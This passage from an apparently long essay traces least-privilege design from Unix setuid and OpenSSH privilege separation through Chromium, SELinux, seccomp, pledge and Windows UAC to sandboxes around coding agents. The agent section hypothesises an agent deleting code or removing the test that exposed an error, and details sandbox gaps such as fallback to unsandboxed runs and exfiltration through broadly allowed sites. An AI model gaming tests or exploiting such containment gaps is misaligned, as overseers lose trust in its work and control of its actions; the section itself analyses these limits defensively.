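Official bodies had less success with their own lists. In *Security Design Principles*, a longer version of the article, Smith describes several attempts in the 1990s to write generally accepted principles, most of them aimed at managers. One international effort apparently ran out of money, and an attempt to revive it also failed. In 2001 the US standards agency NIST produced a more technical list of 33 principles. Smith wondered whether such lists belonged mainly in the classroom.

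In his view, economy of mechanism, psychological acceptability and complete mediation had lost influence. Companies sell new versions by adding features, so there was no real market for simplicity. Users put up with passwords but did not find them acceptable. Firewalls, spam filters and antivirus programs each made part of an access decision, often without enough information to make all of it.

Two of these three principles correspond closely to requirements for a reference monitor, which must be small and check every access. If Smith is right, the profession kept least privilege on its list while giving up much of what the 1970s researchers thought they needed to enforce it. His case is weaker for complete mediation than for simplicity. Saltzer and Schroeder asked for a check on every access, but they did not require a single component to make all the checks. Several filters can satisfy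 the principle together, as long as no request can bypass the filter that has the information needed to refuse it.

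## Unix servers and browsers that give up privileges

The researchers at Bell Laboratories who created Unix had worked on Multics, but they gave their own system much simpler protection. Unix identified each user by a number, and user zero was root, the administrator account. According to Shmatikov's lecture slides *UNIX Security*, root can modify the operating system and run commands as any other user. Apart from the permissions on individual files, Unix distinguished mainly between root and everyone else, so a program that needed one of root's powers normally got all of them. Programmers later found ways for servers, and then web browsers, to give up most of that power.

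### Why servers ran as root

Ordinary users sometimes need one of root's powers. Changing a password, for example, means editing a file that only root may write to. Dennis Ritchie addressed this with the *setuid* bit, a mark on a program file that makes the program run with the permissions of the file's owner instead of those of the person who starts it. *Setuid Demystified* (Chen, Wagner and Dean, 2002) traces the bit to a 1973 patent application. If root owns the password-changing program and has set the bit, anyone can use the program to edit the file. Tymshare's compiler also combined its own permissions with a user's, but it could damage only one directory, whereas a user who tricked a setuid-root program could take over the machine.

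Network servers often had to start as root. A server accepts connections at a numbered *port*, and on Unix only root could open ports below 1024, which the standard services used. This restriction stopped an ordinary user of a shared machine from setting up a fake mail server at port 25. Some servers also needed root to read secret keys or to start programs on behalf of whoever had logged in. Servers that started as root often kept running as root.

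In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the internet. The worm spread partly through the finger service, which let people look up who was using a computer. The finger server copied each request into a 512-byte space without checking its length. The worm sent a longer request, and the excess overwrote the address at which the server was due to continue. The server then ran instructions in the request that opened a command shell, and the worm used the shell to copy itself over. The worm also used a debugging feature in Sendmail, the most common mail server, that let a remote sender run commands. A widely repeated estimate, not based on a count, put the number of infected machines at 6,000.

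The finger server only needed to start one lookup program and send back the output. Unix also let it start any other program, read the file of encrypted passwords and connect to other computers, and the worm did all three. None of this required root, but a similar flaw in a server that ran as root would have exposed everything on the machine.

### Dropping privileges in the right order

A server that needs root only at startup can use it and then give it up, in four steps:

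1. *Open the port and the key files.* Unix checks permission when a program opens something and not at each later use, so the server can go on using both after it has lost root. (Saltzer and Schroeder had warned against relying on earlier checks, but here the practice is useful.)
2. *Restrict the file tree.* The call `chroot` makes one directory look like the top of the file system. If that directory is empty, the server has nothing left to open. Only root can make this call, and a program that stays root can get out again.
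3. *Give up groups.* A Unix process also has the permissions of one or more groups of users.
4. *Give up the user identity.* The server switches to an account that owns nothing.

The last step has to come last because the others need root. If a server gives up its identity too early, it can't open the port, and somebody notices at once. A mistake with groups is easier to miss. Each process has three user numbers: a *real* one for whoever started it, an *effective* one that the system uses for most access checks, and a *saved* one from which the process can restore an earlier identity. It has three group numbers as well. Chen and colleagues follow a process that user 100, in group 200, has started with the privileges of user 0 and group 0. On Linux, the order of the two calls changes the result:

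| Real / effective / saved | Groups first | User first |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | User 100/0/0, group 200/0/0 | User 100/0/0, group 200/0/0 |
| After the first call | User 100/0/0, group 200/200/200 | User 100/100/100, group 200/0/0 |
| After the second call | User 100/100/100, group 200/200/200 | User 100/100/100, group 200/200/0 |

The zero at the end of the last column lets an intruder who takes over the process restore the privileged group.

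The system calls caused confusion. POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, made the effect of `setuid` depend on whether a process had "appropriate privileges" and left the definition of that phrase to each system. Chen and colleagues found that a successful call on FreeBSD changed all three user numbers. On Linux and Solaris, it changed all three for root but only the effective number for anyone else, and it reported success in both cases.

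Reading kernel code by hand was slow and unreliable, so they wrote a program that put a process into each possible state, tried every call and recorded what happened. Three 32-bit numbers allow 2<sup>96</sup> states, but eight were enough for a program that uses root and one ordinary account, because the kernels only compared the numbers with each other and with zero. They used the resulting model to find errors in the manuals and a Linux bug that could leave a process with root's access to files even though none of its three user numbers was still zero.

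Sendmail's developers made two mistakes of this kind. Version 8.10.1 ran as root to reach the mail queue, then called `setuid` to give root up before doing anything risky for the user. Because of a Linux bug, a malicious user could start Sendmail without the marker that carried "appropriate privileges", and the call then left root in the saved number. In version 8.12.0 the developers stopped using root for this job and gave the program only a group that could write to the queue. But the call that dropped the group now came from a process that wasn't root, so it left the group in the saved number. By removing one privilege they had broken the code for removing another. (An attacker still needed a separate flaw to take over Sendmail in either case.)

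Chen and colleagues recommended a newer call, `setresuid`, which sets each user ID explicitly. They also recommended that programs check the IDs afterwards, then try to regain root and treat it as an error if the attempt succeeds.

### Splitting the login server

A login server can't give up root at startup. It has to create a terminal for each user, prove its identity with a private key whenever the two sides renew their encryption, and start programs under the user's account. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they split OpenSSH, a free program for logging in to remote computers, so that most of its code could run without root. For every connection a small process, the *monitor*, keeps root and starts an unprivileged process to handle all the network traffic. The second process has an otherwise unused account and an empty directory, and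 it must ask the monitor for anything that requires root. A login goes as follows:

1. The unprivileged process asks for the numbers it needs to agree an encryption key with the caller. The monitor reads them from a file, and will do this only once.
2. It asks the monitor to sign a summary of the exchange with the server's private key. It receives the signature but never the key.
3. It passes on the user name, and the monitor looks it up.
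4. It passes on the password or other proof, and the monitor decides whether to accept it.
5. It hands over the state of the session and exits. The monitor starts a new process under the user's identity, which carries on from there.

The monitor accepts only requests for the current stage and shuts down if it receives any other. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the unprivileged process has authority to obtain a signature but no permission to read the key. After login, the monitor opens the user's terminal and passes the open connection to the unprivileged process, much as Hardy wanted users to pass capabilities to the compiler.

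About 68 per cent of OpenSSH's code, including outside libraries, now ran without special privilege. That was 17,589 lines, while 8,391 kept it. The monitor was only 900 lines. Provos and colleagues changed about 2 per cent of OpenSSH's existing lines and added about 3,000 new ones. Logins took less than a hundredth of a second longer. Assuming that errors occur evenly throughout the code, they estimated that two thirds of future programming errors would no longer give an attacker extra privileges.

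They also went through five known flaws that had given attackers root, or might have done:

| Flaw | Who could exploit it | What the attacker gets after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow in code that processes network packets | Anyone who could connect | An unprivileged process |
| Memory error in the zlib compression library | Anyone who could connect | An unprivileged process |
| Error in challenge-response login | Anyone who could connect | An unprivileged process |
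| Off-by-one error in the channel code | A logged-in user | That user's own permissions |
| Error in passing Kerberos login tickets | A logged-in user | That user's own permissions |

This is better evidence than the line count, because some of these flaws were discovered only after the new version was built. The zlib error was in a third-party library, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code would have found it.

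An attacker who controlled the unprivileged process could still use up computing time or connect to other machines on the local network, although a filter on system calls could restrict this. The attacker could also look for a flaw in the operating system or in the monitor's handling of requests. OpenSSH later made privilege separation mandatory.

### Chromium's two modules

Web browsers had a similar problem on a larger scale. Most ran as a single process with all the user's permissions, so a flaw in the code for displaying pictures could let a web page install software or read private documents. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes the design of the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is built and compares it to OpenSSH's.

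The *rendering engine* reads web pages, runs their scripts and produces an image of each page. It runs in a sandbox that blocks nearly all direct access to the user's files. The *browser kernel* manages files, saved passwords, windows and the network. It also fetches website icons, but sends them to a rendering engine for decoding because image decoders have often had flaws. The rendering engine sends back a plain bitmap.

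Uploading a file requires access that the sandbox denies to a rendering engine. When a user clicks the upload button, the browser kernel displays the list of files and records which one the user picks. That rendering engine may then upload only that file. The user's choice adds one file to *N*, and the browser adds the same file to *H* without another prompt.

"The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser" tested the design against the 129 vulnerabilities that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had fixed in the year to July 2008. For each one, it identified which module would have contained the flaw if Chromium had had it.

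| Vulnerabilities | Rendering engine | Browser kernel | Could not classify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87 | 33 | 9 | 129 |
| Those that let an attacker run any code | 38 | 11 | 5 | 54 |

The sandbox was meant to contain 38 of the most serious flaws, or 70 per cent of them. Moving more code into the sandbox would have added little protection, because eight of the 11 serious flaws in the browser kernel came from passing unchecked input to operating system calls, which some part of a browser has to make.

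"The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser" was written by Google employees, and it describes counting vulnerabilities as an imperfect measure, since one Firefox entry could cover 20 or 30 separate bugs. The browser kernel was also much larger than OpenSSH's 900-line monitor. It had about 700,000 lines of code, compared with a million in the rendering engine. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with all the user's permissions, because existing websites depended on them.

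### One process for each website

The 2008 design protected the user's files from the web, but not websites from each other. Browsers follow the *same-origin policy*, which generally stops a page from reading another site's data. In Chromium, only the rendering engine enforced this policy. An attacker who took over a rendering engine could therefore get every saved password and every website's cookies, the tokens that keep a user logged in.

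Barth and colleagues accepted this to keep existing websites working. Pages routinely include pictures from other sites, and the browser kernel could not distinguish a legitimate request for one from an attacker's. Before Chrome's first release, they found a flaw in it that showed the effect. A malicious page could use an XML feature to request another document and try to read it. The browser kernel blocked requests for files on the user's disk but allowed requests for documents from other websites.

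When a rendering engine showed a shop's page, *H* included the user's bank and email sessions. This mattered more as people moved their private data from their own disks to websites. Google was already working on a remedy when researchers disclosed the Spectre attacks in January 2018. A modern processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the processor's fast memory that a program can detect by timing its own reads. Researchers showed that a script on a web page could use these traces to read other data in the same process. The attack didn't depend on a browser bug, so browser makers couldn't stop it by fixing one.

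Chrome uses *site isolation*, which gives each website its own process and relies on the operating system to keep the processes apart. The main browser process has to track which site each rendering process belongs to and deny it access to other sites' cookies and passwords. An advertisement embedded in a news page now needs its own process, although both appear in one window. Browsers had not been built for this. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) reports that the change took almost 450,000 lines of code, raised memory use by 9 to 13 per cent and slowed page loading by less than 2.25 per cent.

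Chrome 67 enabled Site Isolation for all sites on desktop computers, and Chrome 77 enabled it on Android for sites where users log in, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*. Mozilla later began rolling out its own version for Firefox (The Hacker News, 2021).

Compatibility limited this isolation. Two addresses under example.com share a process because some pages change their exact origin while running. Pictures and scripts from other sites still enter a page's process because the web allows pages to include them. PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code* quotes Oskov on bypasses his team had recently fixed in several browser features.

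### Bernstein's objection

Daniel J. Bernstein, a mathematician in Chicago, began writing the mail server qmail in 1995 because he was sick of Sendmail's security holes. He divided it among several accounts, and his documentation presented this as a security measure. In 1997 he offered $500 for the first verifiable security hole. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (Bernstein, 2007), he reported that nobody had found one, but he no longer thought the separate accounts had helped. He now considered least privilege "fundamentally wrong" and a distraction from better work.

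Bernstein sees a security hole as a kind of bug, so he defines progress as fewer bugs, less code or less *trusted* code. By trusted code he means code that could violate the user's security requirements if it misbehaved, which is close to the trusted computing base. Taking permissions away from a program often achieves none of the three. Researchers had confined a Netscape helper program that looked up websites' network addresses so that it could not access the disk. An attacker who exploited a bug in the program could still supply false addresses and steal the user's web connections, so the bug still needed fixing. Similarly, an intruder who took over qmail's program for sending mail could steal or alter everyone's outgoing messages. He concluded that qmail had survived because it was short and had few bugs.

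He preferred to restrict code so that it was harmless whatever it did. His example is a program that converts a JPEG picture into a bitmap. It would run in an empty directory under an unused account, with a memory limit and no way to open files or start processes. An attacker who took it over could choose the bitmap, but whoever made the picture could already do that.

This recipe uses the same Unix tools as privilege dropping, and it produces a program whose *H* matches a very small *N*. Bernstein's complaint therefore seems to be that privilege dropping stops too early. The Netscape helper could have held exactly the permissions it needed and still been dangerous, like the backup program that has to read every file. So *H* = *N* shouldn't be treated as proof of safety, but that doesn't make surplus permissions harmless. *Qmail retrospective* (2025), a programmer's blog post, argues for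 limiting damage on practical grounds, since an attacker who crashes an online shop does less harm than one who steals its customers' card details.

Qmail is also weak evidence against dividing programs up, because it was both short and divided. Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, objects that Bernstein compared it only with Sendmail and ignored newer rivals such as Postfix, which also splits its work among separate processes. Qmail's security record didn't last, either. Bernstein had mentioned a possible overflow that Georgi Guninski had pointed out, but thought the standard memory limits made it harmless. In 2020 the security company Qualys published a working remote attack, based on flaws Guninski had reported in 2005, that let an intruder run commands as almost any user except root.

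Bernstein was right about browsers, though. A year before Chrome appeared, he wrote that an operating system does nothing to stop one web page from stealing another's data inside the same browser. Chrome's 2008 design would have failed his test for that reason, and site isolation comes much closer to passing it. Programs that combine data from many sources are harder to fix. A mail reader that lists the subject lines of a hundred messages needs access to all of them, and a bug in the list-handling code could let one message alter the entry for another. Bernstein suggested processing each subject line separately and merging them only at the last step, so that only the merging code has to be correct.

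## Operating-system limits on programs, from SELinux to pledge

Programmers rewrote OpenSSH and Chromium to give up privileges, but an administrator who runs a hundred other programs cannot rewrite them all. From the 1980s onward, designers tried putting the limits into the operating system, which could restrict a program to a fixed set of operations whatever its code tried to do.

### Type enforcement

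Honeywell engineers developed the approach behind SELinux, the best-known system of this kind, while designing a computer to exceed A1, the Orange Book's highest grade. They needed to control how the computer printed classified documents. Every page had to carry its classification at the top and bottom. One program, the labeller, added these markings, and another sent the pages to the printer. The system had to ensure that every document went through the labeller and that no program altered the pages afterwards.

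Boebert and Kain (1985), in *A Practical Alternative to Hierarchical Integrity Policies*, explain why the engineers' attempt to use integrity levels did not work. Such levels, of the kind Biba proposed, stop less reliable data from flowing into more reliable data. If labelled and unlabelled pages had the same level, a hostile program could remove the labels. If labelled pages had a higher level, the labeller had to write to a level above its own, so it needed an exemption like those of the trusted subjects in the Bell–LaPadula model.

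Their alternative, *type enforcement*, is a form of mandatory access control without ranks. Each running program belongs to a *domain*, each object has a *type*, and a central table lists what each domain may do to each type. Only the labeller's domain may write objects of the type "labelled", and the printer program accepts no other type. Type enforcement could also have prevented the deletion at Kyoto University by giving the logs and the research data different types and letting the backup script delete only logs.

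Badger, Sterne and colleagues (1995), in *A Domain and Type Enforcement UNIX Prototype*, found that large tables soon became too complex to use. To make policies easier to write, they designed a policy language and assigned types to whole directories at a time. Their rules also applied to root, so an intruder who took over a server running as root got only the access that the server's domain allowed.

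### Reading an SELinux rule

The US National Security Agency released Security-Enhanced Linux, or SELinux, in 2000, and Linux developers added it to the standard kernel in 2003. It uses type enforcement alongside the ordinary Unix permissions, and an access must satisfy both. A simplified rule for the Apache web server looks like this:

`allow httpd_t httpd_log_t:file { create open append };`

- `allow` grants a permission. SELinux refuses anything that no rule allows, so this is default deny.
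- `httpd_t` is the domain of the web server's processes.
- `httpd_log_t` is the type of the web server's logs.
- `file` limits the rule to ordinary files, as opposed to directories or network connections.
- The words in braces are the permitted operations.

The rule allows a process in the web server's domain to create, open and append to ordinary files that have the web-log type. It does not grant `write`, so an intruder who took over Apache could add false entries to the log but could not change earlier ones.

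### Fedora's strict policy and its replacement

Someone had to write rules like this for everything a Linux system runs. The NSA supplied a *strict* policy that tried to cover it all, and the developers of Fedora, a free version of Linux sponsored by Red Hat, tested that policy in 2004 while preparing Fedora Core 2. According to eWeek, it was too restrictive for some users, so Fedora Core 2 shipped with SELinux turned off.

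According to Fedora Project Wiki's *Discussion of Policies*, the developers then decided to concentrate on protecting programs that listened on the network, since intruders came in that way. The resulting *targeted* policy, in Fedora Core 3, confined about ten domains and put ordinary users' programs in a new domain called `unconfined_t`. *What is SELinux targeted policy?* (Walsh, 2004) lists Apache, the domain name server and the time server among the programs the policy covered. If SELinux stopped Apache from running the way an administrator wanted, the administrator could turn off protection for Apache alone.

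Dan Walsh, who maintained the policy at Red Hat, wrote in 2005 that users shouldn't really notice SELinux. Corsepius (2005), a Fedora user, replied that "tiny little problems" interfered in many places. In a typical case, somebody writes a web page in a home directory and moves it to the web server's folder. The file keeps the SELinux type it had in the home directory, so Apache can't read it. An administrator who checks the Unix permissions finds nothing wrong. One command stops SELinux enforcing its rules on the whole machine, and the page appears. Turning off enforcement became so common that Major Hayden, a Linux engineer, set up a website called Stop Disabling SELinux.

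Another quick fix is to generate the policy from the logs. In *permissive mode*, SELinux records the actions it would have refused but allows them, and a tool called `audit2allow` turns those records into new rules. These rules can make *H* too large. For the misplaced web page, the tool would write a rule that lets Apache read every file with the home-directory type, when the right repair is to relabel one file. If an attack is under way during the recording, the new rules may permit that too. The same rules can also make *H* too small, because they omit anything the program didn't do in that period, such as renewing a certificate once a year.

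### AppArmor's path rules

AppArmor, which began as SubDomain at the security company Immunix, identifies files by their paths and needs no labels. A profile for a time server might contain the lines `/etc/ntp.conf r,`, which lets the server read its configuration, and `/var/lib/ntp/ntp.drift rw,`, which lets it read and write one data file. An administrator can understand those lines without learning a set of types. The misplaced web page is not a problem either, because its path is now inside the server's folder.

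AppArmor's path-based rules have a weakness because a Unix file can have more than one name. Suppose a confined program may write anywhere in `/srv/shared`, and an unconfined program creates a second name there for a file stored elsewhere. The confined program can then change that file. Under SELinux, the file would keep its type whatever name a program used. AppArmor's tools can also build profiles from logs, with the same drawbacks.

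### Filtering system calls

A program can open a file, connect to the network or start another program only by making a *system call*, a request to the kernel. In 2002 OpenBSD, a free Unix-like system, adopted systrace, a tool by Niels Provos that compared each call and its arguments with a policy. Systrace could generate the policy by recording the program's calls, or prompt the user when a call had no rule.

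In 2003 Tal Garfinkel of Stanford described a flaw that could affect tools of this kind:

1. A program asks to open a file. The file's name is in the program's own memory.
2. The checking tool reads the name, finds `/tmp/notes` and approves the call.
3. Another thread of the same program changes the name to `/etc/passwd`.
4. The kernel reads the name again and opens the password file.

In 2007, Robert Watson of Cambridge University demonstrated working attacks on systrace and similar tools. The attacks exploited *race conditions*, in which the result depends on which of two actions happens first. OpenBSD removed systrace in 2016.

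Linux's seccomp avoids this race by giving the filter less information. The first version, in 2005, left a process with four system calls: read, write, exit and return from a signal. Since 2012 programs have been able to supply their own filters. A filter can examine the number of the call and the numbers passed with it, but it can't follow a memory address to read a file name. It can therefore block every attempt to open a file, but it can't allow `/tmp/notes` and refuse `/etc/passwd`. Network addresses are also stored in memory, so a filter can't limit a program to connecting to one machine.

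Docker, which runs programs in isolated packages called containers, made a seccomp filter its default in 2016. The filter blocked about 44 of more than 300 system calls. Because the same filter had to work for almost every container, any one container could still make many calls it did not need. For years, Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, left such filters off unless an administrator enabled them.

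Two other mechanisms let a program limit itself more precisely:

- *Capsicum*, which Watson and colleagues presented in 2010 and FreeBSD adopted, brings in Hardy's capabilities. A program opens the files it needs and then enters a mode in which it can't open anything by its global name. Each open file carries its own set of rights, such as reading without writing. Meyer (2016), in *svn commit*, added it even to small FreeBSD programs such as `echo` and `sleep`.
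- *Landlock*, part of Linux since 2021, lets any program confine itself to chosen directories without help from an administrator. It can tell one path from another, which a seccomp filter can't.

### pledge and unveil

OpenBSD replaced long lists of system calls with a few dozen named groups. A program calls `pledge` with the names of the groups it will still need, and the kernel disables the rest. The following example, which omits error checks, is for an invented program that receives temperature readings over an already open connection and writes them to a new file each day.

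```c
read_settings("/etc/tempd.conf");
unveil("/var/tempd", "wc");
pledge("stdio wpath cpath", NULL);
record_readings();
```

The program first reads its configuration. The call to `unveil` then hides every file outside `/var/tempd`, where the program may write (`w`) and create (`c`) files. The call to `pledge` keeps three groups of system calls: `stdio` for using files and connections that are already open, `wpath` for opening files to write, and `cpath` for creating and deleting them.

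Suppose an intruder takes control during the last line. The list doesn't include `inet` or `exec`, so the kernel kills the program if it tries to connect to another machine or start a shell. If it tries to overwrite its own configuration file, the kernel reports that no such file exists. The program can't restore what it gave up, because later calls can only remove groups, according to OpenBSD's manual page *pledge(2)*. A programmer can choose to receive an error instead, but the default is to kill the program, which prevents it from continuing in a state its author never tested.

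Beck's 2018 slides, *Pledge, and Unveil, in OpenBSD*, show how this works with privilege separation. OpenBSD's time server has three processes. One pledges `stdio inet` to talk to other time servers, one pledges `stdio dns` to look up their addresses, and the third can set the clock. Chrome needed `unveil` as well, because some of its pledged processes still had to read files, and `pledge` alone couldn't keep them away from the user's SSH keys.

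In the first release with `pledge`, OpenBSD's developers applied it to 453 of the 707 programs in the base system, or 64 per cent (OpenBSD 2016). The work exposed bugs in the time server and the system logger, among others, and led the developers to split two more programs into separate processes. In *going full pledge*, Unangst argues that converting even trivial programs was worthwhile, because an idea that works for the first five programs may be too much trouble for the next five, whereas converting a hundred gives some confidence about the next hundred.

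Use of `unveil` began more slowly. Beck counted about 40 programs in 2018, and a 2019 list from OpenBSD names more than 60.

### Who writes the rules

| Mechanism | Who writes the policy | When it takes effect | What happens on a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELinux, AppArmor | The Linux distributor or the administrator | When the program starts | The operation fails and the system logs it |
| seccomp | The programmer, or whoever starts the program | When a process installs the filter | An error or the end of the process, as the filter specifies |
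| Capsicum | The programmer | When the program enters the restricted mode | The operation fails |
| Landlock | The programmer, or whoever starts the program | When a process restricts itself | The operation fails |
| `pledge` | The programmer | Usually after start-up | The kernel kills the program |
| `unveil` | The programmer | Usually after start-up | The file seems not to exist, or access fails |

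The timing of a restriction affects how closely a program's permissions can match what it needs. *How to pledge a program* (2023) points out that many programs need broad access only while they start. A programmer can put the call to `pledge` just after that stage. A policy that an administrator applies from outside normally has to cover start-up and everything after it, so the program keeps permissions it no longer needs.

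A programmer also knows better than an administrator what the program will do next. But this method needs a willing programmer, so it can't confine a program whose author is careless or hostile. It also works poorly for a program whose job is to start other programs. On OpenBSD, a newly started program normally runs without a pledge until it makes its own. The parent program can set limits in advance, but Beck called that feature "not easy to use today".

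### Sandboxes around coding agents

An agent that writes software runs compilers, tests, package installers and short scripts that the model has just written. None of these programs can be relied on to restrict itself, so the companies that make coding agents have gone back to limits applied from outside the program.

Two prominent agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox, on macOS. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, which starts a command with a restricted view of the computer's files and network. Codex also adds a seccomp filter, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. These arrangements change quickly. As recently as November 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described Codex using Landlock to protect files on Linux.

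Codex turns its sandbox on by default. Commands can change files in the project and in temporary directories, but they have no network access. Anything further requires approval, usually from the user. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says the design is partly meant to reduce "approval fatigue", since users no longer have to confirm every harmless command.

In the cloud version of Codex, a setup stage has the network access and passwords needed to install other software. Codex then removes the passwords and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts. Unix servers similarly gave up root privileges after opening their ports.

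Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic. When it is on, commands can write to the project and a temporary directory, and they reach the network through a *proxy*, a relay outside the sandbox that checks the name of each site. Commands can still read most files on the computer, including those that hold passwords, unless the user blocks them. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so the agent's file-editing tools and many of its add-ons run outside it. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, though one setting makes it refuse to start instead. This default is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

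Both products stop commands from editing the agent's own settings files, even those inside the project. Anthropic says this is because a command that could change those files could grant itself permissions. In 1972, Anderson's panel required the same protection for a reference monitor's data.

These sandboxes can express where a command may write and which sites it may contact. They can't express most of what a user means by a task. Suppose someone asks an agent to correct a date in a billing program. The sandbox can keep it inside the project, but there it may also delete the rest of the billing code or remove the test that revealed the error. (Codex makes the project's `.git` directory read-only, so versions already saved there would survive.)

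Network rules have the same limitation. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad site such as github.com may give an intruder a way to send data out. The proxy normally approves connections by site name and doesn't examine their encrypted contents, so it can't distinguish the user's repository from an attacker's.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who works in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, and asks an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. A policy that fits this request would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else in GitLab. The operating system may be unable to distinguish posting the comment from deleting the project, because both can be encrypted messages to the same site. Christodorescu and colleagues add that a policy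 usually comes from a developer or from analysis of a program's code, and an agent has no fixed program to analyse. Fedora's engineers could write rules for Apache in advance because it does much the same job on every machine. For the GitLab comment, somebody would have to write the rules after the user makes the request, and enforce them at a point where the issue number is still visible.

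## Permission decisions left to users, from Windows to phone apps

SELinux and `pledge` depend on an administrator or programmer who knows what a program should do. Home computers and phones run software from a great many authors, and their owners are usually their only administrators. From about 2001 the makers of Windows, Android and Chrome increasingly left permission decisions to the owner, who had to approve a program's permissions when installing it or while it was running.

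### Administrator by default

Windows began as a single-user system that made no distinction between the machine, its main user and its administrator, according to Microsoft's *Evolving the Windows 11 User Model*. Windows NT, which Microsoft built for businesses, distinguished administrators from *standard users*, who can't change the system or other people's files. Windows XP brought the NT design to home computers in 2001. But according to Microsoft's *Understanding and Configuring User Account Control in Windows Vista*, the XP setup wizard made every account an administrator by default, so any program the owner started could change the whole machine.

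Programmers came to depend on users having administrator rights, often without noticing. Russinovich's *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control* describes programs that saved each user's settings in the folder for installed software. Standard users can't write to that folder, but most users were administrators, so the programs worked and their developers had no reason to change them. Anyone who switched to a standard account found that some programs failed, which gave them a good reason to switch back.

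Windows itself also made standard accounts impractical. In Windows XP, one permission covered changing both the clock and the time zone. Only administrators had it by default, because security protocols such as Kerberos rely on the clock. Companies that gave their office staff standard accounts still had to make travelling employees administrators so that their calendars would show the right times abroad. The time zone affects only how the computer displays the time, and Windows Vista gave it a separate permission that every user had.

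Microsoft recommended standard accounts for XP in *Applying the Principle of Least Privilege to User Accounts on Windows XP*. But Michael Howard, one of its security managers, told eWeek in *Users Overlook XPs Non-Admin Security* that most users didn't know they could set one up. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Illinois worked on the software instead. In *A Black Box Tracing Technique to Identify Causes of Least Privilege Incompatibilities*, Shuo Chen, Dunagan and colleagues traced running programs to find out what they needed administrator rights for. A developer could then repair the program, or an administrator could adjust the local policy without waiting for a new version.

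### How User Account Control works

Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007, introduced User Account Control (UAC). It let people keep their administrator accounts while running most programs with a standard user's permissions. Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* explains that you are still an administrator on your computer, but your word processor isn't.

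1. *Signing in.* Windows attaches a *token* to every running program, recording the user's identity, groups and privileges. When an administrator signs in, Vista creates two tokens, one with full rights and one with roughly those of a standard user.
2. *Starting a program.* Windows normally gives the program the limited token.
3. *Requesting more.* A program can declare in its *manifest*, a file of information about itself, that it needs administrator rights. Windows has to guess about older installers, partly by looking for words such as "setup" or "install" in the file name.
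4. *Prompting.* Windows switches to a separate desktop, where other programs can't imitate the prompt or click on it. An administrator only has to approve. A standard user needs somebody with an administrator's password.
5. *Elevation.* If the user approves, the program starts with the full token and keeps it until it exits.

The limited token keeps the user's membership of the Administrators group but marks it "deny only", so Windows still applies rules that deny administrators access but ignores rules that grant it. Suppose Ruth belongs to the Administrators group and the sales group, and a file's access control list denies access to administrators but allows it to sales. If Windows removed the Administrators group from her limited token, her ordinary programs could open a file that her elevated programs could not. Because the token keeps the group as "deny only", Windows blocks her ordinary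 programs too.

Programs with different tokens still share a screen and a set of personal files. Vista therefore gives each program an *integrity level*. Ordinary programs run at medium, elevated ones at high, and Internet Explorer's protected mode at low. By default, a program can't write to an object at a higher level or send simulated keystrokes to a higher-level program's windows. These rules are close to the Biba model.

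Vista also had to run software written on the assumption that every user was an administrator. If an old program tries to create `C:\Windows\Application.ini` and isn't allowed to, Windows creates the file in a private folder belonging to the user. When the program reads the file later, Windows looks for the private copy first. The program works as if it could write to the system folder, without ever having permission to do so. Russinovich notes that Windows doesn't redirect executable files. If it did, a program that updated itself from a standard account would end up with a private copy that the administrator's updates wouldn't change.

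An approved program gets far more access than it needs. An installer may need only to write to one folder and add one entry to the *registry*, the Windows database of settings, but the full token lets it change almost anything on the machine. UAC therefore made *H* much smaller for most programs but left it very large for any program the user approved at a prompt.

### What the prompts changed

Vista's users disliked the prompts. In October 2008 Microsoft published figures from computers whose owners had agreed to send it data, which Fathi discussed in *User Account Control*. The table below refers to Service Pack 1, Vista's first major update.

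| Measure | Vista at first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% (Service Pack 1) |
| Different programs and tasks that caused prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 (August 2008) |
| Windows's own components among the 50 most frequent causes | 17 | 29 (Service Pack 1) |
| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% (Service Pack 1) |

The second row is the best evidence in UAC's favour. Programs that needlessly required administrator rights now interrupted their users, and many developers seem to have rewritten them. The share of Windows components in the top 50 rose partly because other companies had cut their prompts faster than Microsoft had. Fathi also attributes part of the fall in sessions with prompts to people installing software and changing settings less often once they have had a computer for a while.

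The approval rate is harder to interpret. Fathi worried that people were approving prompts out of habit, but most people who start an installer want the program, so approving the prompt is usually right. A laboratory study gives more reason for concern, because only 13 per cent of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. With new designs the figure rose to 83 per cent, although someone who knows why a prompt appeared may still not know whether the program is honest.

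Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) studied Vista users at the University of British Columbia and interviewed them about their accounts. Most participants were unaware of low-privileged accounts or had no motivation to use them, and most did not understand the prompts or consider them carefully. In a related 2010 paper on Vista and Windows 7, they reported that all 45 participants used an administrator account. They judged that 69 per cent did not use UAC correctly, and 91 per cent did not know the benefits of a standard account or the risks of an administrator account.

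Even an attentive user had little information on which to base a decision. A prompt named a program and usually its publisher, but didn't list the changes the program would make, so a legitimate installer and a malicious one could cause the same prompt. Microsoft's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* predicted that attackers who found no other way past UAC would almost certainly get the user to approve their program.

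### Windows 7 and automatic elevation

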